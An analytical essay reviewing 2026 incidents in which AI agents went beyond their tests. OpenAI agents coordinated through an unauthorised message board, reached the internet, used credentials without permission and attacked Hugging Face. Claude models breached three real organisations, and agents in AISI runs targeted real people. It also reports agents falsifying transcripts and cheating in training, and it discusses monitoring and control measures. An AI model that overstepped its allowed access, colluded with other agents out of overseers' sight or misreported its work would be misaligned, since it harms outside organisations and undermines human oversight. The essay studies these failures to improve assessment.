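OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

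Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them should have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Mylius's hazard analysis had described a similar organisational failure, in which staff detect a problem but lack the authority to stop the work. But in June, it seems nobody at OpenAI thought stopping was necessary. A rule requiring staff to stop a test when its agents communicate without permission might have changed that decision, whereas a longer list of threats would not have.

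### Was the system card wrong?

The attack does not clearly contradict what OpenAI had written about Sol. The internal model carried out most of it. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that the internal model had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but its attempts to gain wider access from there failed. OpenAI gave the version of Sol released in August the same "High" rating. In late August, the online July card still had its original conclusion about hacking.

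However, OpenAI also concluded that the agents as a group had successfully attacked well-defended systems, and METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The card gave readers a reasonable idea of what one Sol agent could do, but it did not cover what hundreds of agents running on different models could do together. One of its tests let Sol pursue many lines of investigation at once, but with supervision and redirection along the way.

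The card also did not cover the internal model, because OpenAI writes such cards for models that it releases. On 21 July, OpenAI had described the internal model as "pre-release" and more capable than Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, it called the model an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference matters because OpenAI would eventually have written a card for a model it planned to release, but might never have written one for a model meant for internal research.

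An earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came closer to the danger. It covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rather than models awaiting release. METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become much more robust within months.

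The July agents fit this description only loosely, since OpenAI had started their test runs itself. But OpenAI did not know that the agents were working together, and they set up their message board again after it had rebuilt the service. METR had therefore identified roughly the right threat. But its assessment window closed on 16 March, and OpenAI began training the research models, including the one behind the attack, in May and June, so METR could warn about the trend but could not have tested that model.

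### Claude models in a partner's test environment

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a test environment provided by an outside partner, but a faulty configuration had left the environment connected to the internet.

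*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) identifies the models involved as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. Each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. All three at first mistook the real systems for part of a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, which dates the earliest incident to April. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches.

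METR's risk report had also covered Anthropic's internal agents, and had assessed whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to act without permission. In these incidents, a model could do harm without any motive to escape, just by starting the task its testers had set, because nothing separated the exercise from the outside world. An assessor who had listed "no internet access" among the assumptions about the system would have been wrong. Someone could find that error only by checking the partner's environment, not by testing the model's character.

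Such events are also hard to find by chance. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that six of them were affected. If reviewers had read 1,000 of these runs at random, they would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have needed to read about 55,000. A targeted search is far more efficient. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic looked specifically for signs of internet access, and the company had identified all three incidents by 24 July, a day after starting. The effort of searching is therefore probably not why the April incident went undiscovered for three months.

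### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking evaluation. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, according to Scientific American, so they did not break out of containment. Some contacted real people with malicious files, and some left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. One person targeted by an agent rejected the code it offered.

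Across the seven models, 8 per cent of the 122 runs included an unsanctioned action. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine affected runs. If the runs were divided equally among the models (the true split may differ), Mythos 5 had about 17 and overstepped in about half of them. An assessment of Mythos 5 based on the 8 per cent average would then have greatly underestimated how often it overstepped.

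In the July runs, agents acted against outsiders without being told to. AISI's tests for the GPT-5.6 card had measured what Sol could do to a simulated network when instructed to attack, which is weak evidence of what a model will do uninstructed, even when the same institute tests the same model. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI asks for "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident, which is reasonable because neither model is on sale in the configuration that AISI tested.

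### A test that stopped a release

Assessment appears to have worked better in September, when a concern about a model's conduct, as well as its ability, changed a release decision. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

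Nobody can say whether this prevented any harm, or how much. When an assessment prevents an incident, there is nothing to count, so a list of incidents makes assessments look less effective than they are. But cancelling a release removes only the danger from public use. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face did its damage during a test and was never going to be released.

### Which choices of scope mattered

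The choice that mattered most was to assess models mainly at release. OpenAI later reviewed the internal model's training and found that complex cheating and unauthorised probing of its surroundings had increased during one training run. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which would have reinforced it. A check during training could have found the increase before anyone used the model in a hacking test.

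Assessing agents one at a time was also a serious limitation, because a low rate of misconduct can still matter when many agents run together. Suppose, hypothetically, that one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board. A test of 1,000 separate agents would produce no such case about 90 per cent of the time. If 20,000 agents run at once, the chance that at least one starts a board is 86 per cent, and others can then find it. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that more than 50 joined the main board within hours of one agent's first message. A developer that reports "low absolute rates" should therefore also report how many agents it plans to run.

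The setup of the test environment mattered in all three incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that let them install software, Anthropic's partner had misconfigured its environment, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. An assessment of the whole test, including any contractor, would have shown what each environment made possible.

The test also lacked most of the safeguards that the card describes for the public product, so OpenAI's own research network and outside systems on the internet were more exposed than the card suggests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT. If the same reduction applied to starting message boards in the example above, the chance that at least one of 20,000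 agents would do so would fall from 86 per cent to about 2 per cent. Customers may therefore have been much safer than the incident suggests.

### Known threats and new ones

The table compares what went wrong with what people knew beforehand.

| What happened | What people already knew | Why it still happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinated without permission | The EU Code had listed collusion between AI systems in 2025; OpenAI staff saw messages between agents in May | The leaders handling the July outage did not understand the messages' importance |
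| Agents used credentials without permission | OpenAI had recorded Sol doing this | OpenAI judged serious overstepping rare |
| Agents reached the internet from closed tests | OpenAI and Anthropic intended those tests to be isolated | The barriers had unknown flaws at OpenAI and a faulty configuration at Anthropic's partner |
| Agents with permitted internet access targeted outsiders | OpenAI had disclosed its own incident days earlier | AISI allowed internet access while testing without some safeguards |
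| Hundreds of agents attacked a company to study a test's scorer | OpenAI knows of no earlier case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation | Assessors had no precedent to learn from |

Most of these were known threats that someone had underestimated or failed to contain. Only the last looks new, and it combines persistence, cheating and a shared channel, which were all familiar. That combination is easy to pick out in hindsight, but before July it was one of tens of thousands of possible triples, too many for an assessor using the PRA taxonomy to examine in full. Assessors can't fairly be blamed for failing to predict the whole incident, but they could have acted on the messages they saw in May without predicting it.

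Three incidents are also too few to show which threats assessments usually miss. All three happened during hacking tests, where developers switch safeguards off and keep detailed records. Hacking may predominate in the table partly because of where people looked. People harmed by a model's bad medical advice may never report it, and a company can't disclose incidents in old test runs that it hasn't searched.

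### How much outsiders could check

Much of the account depends on the companies involved. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its researchers received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR also acknowledges that it considered the risk that other companies would stop inviting investigators when it made some of its editorial decisions.

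The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response were outside METR's scope, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of why it did not stop after the warnings in May and June. That reason is the most useful thing for other developers to know. The transcripts were also not fully reliable, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI's claims about what would have prevented the attack also benefit from hindsight. It reports that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but for its review it had improved the monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A fairer test would use misconduct that the monitors' designers had not yet seen.

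### What the developers changed

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It also plans to evaluate models' conduct throughout their life cycle, even if it will never release them, and to expand its tests of interacting agents. These changes quite directly address the gaps in when models were tested and in the number of agents tested together. The capability cut-off could be a weak point, since a slightly less capable model than Sol may still cause trouble in a large group.

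According to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, Anthropic temporarily halted some training, strengthened its security and made organisational changes. It also took responsibility for fixing the problem, even though a partner's environment was involved.

Investigators can't judge whether such changes will work without knowing what caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its team spent six days at OpenAI.
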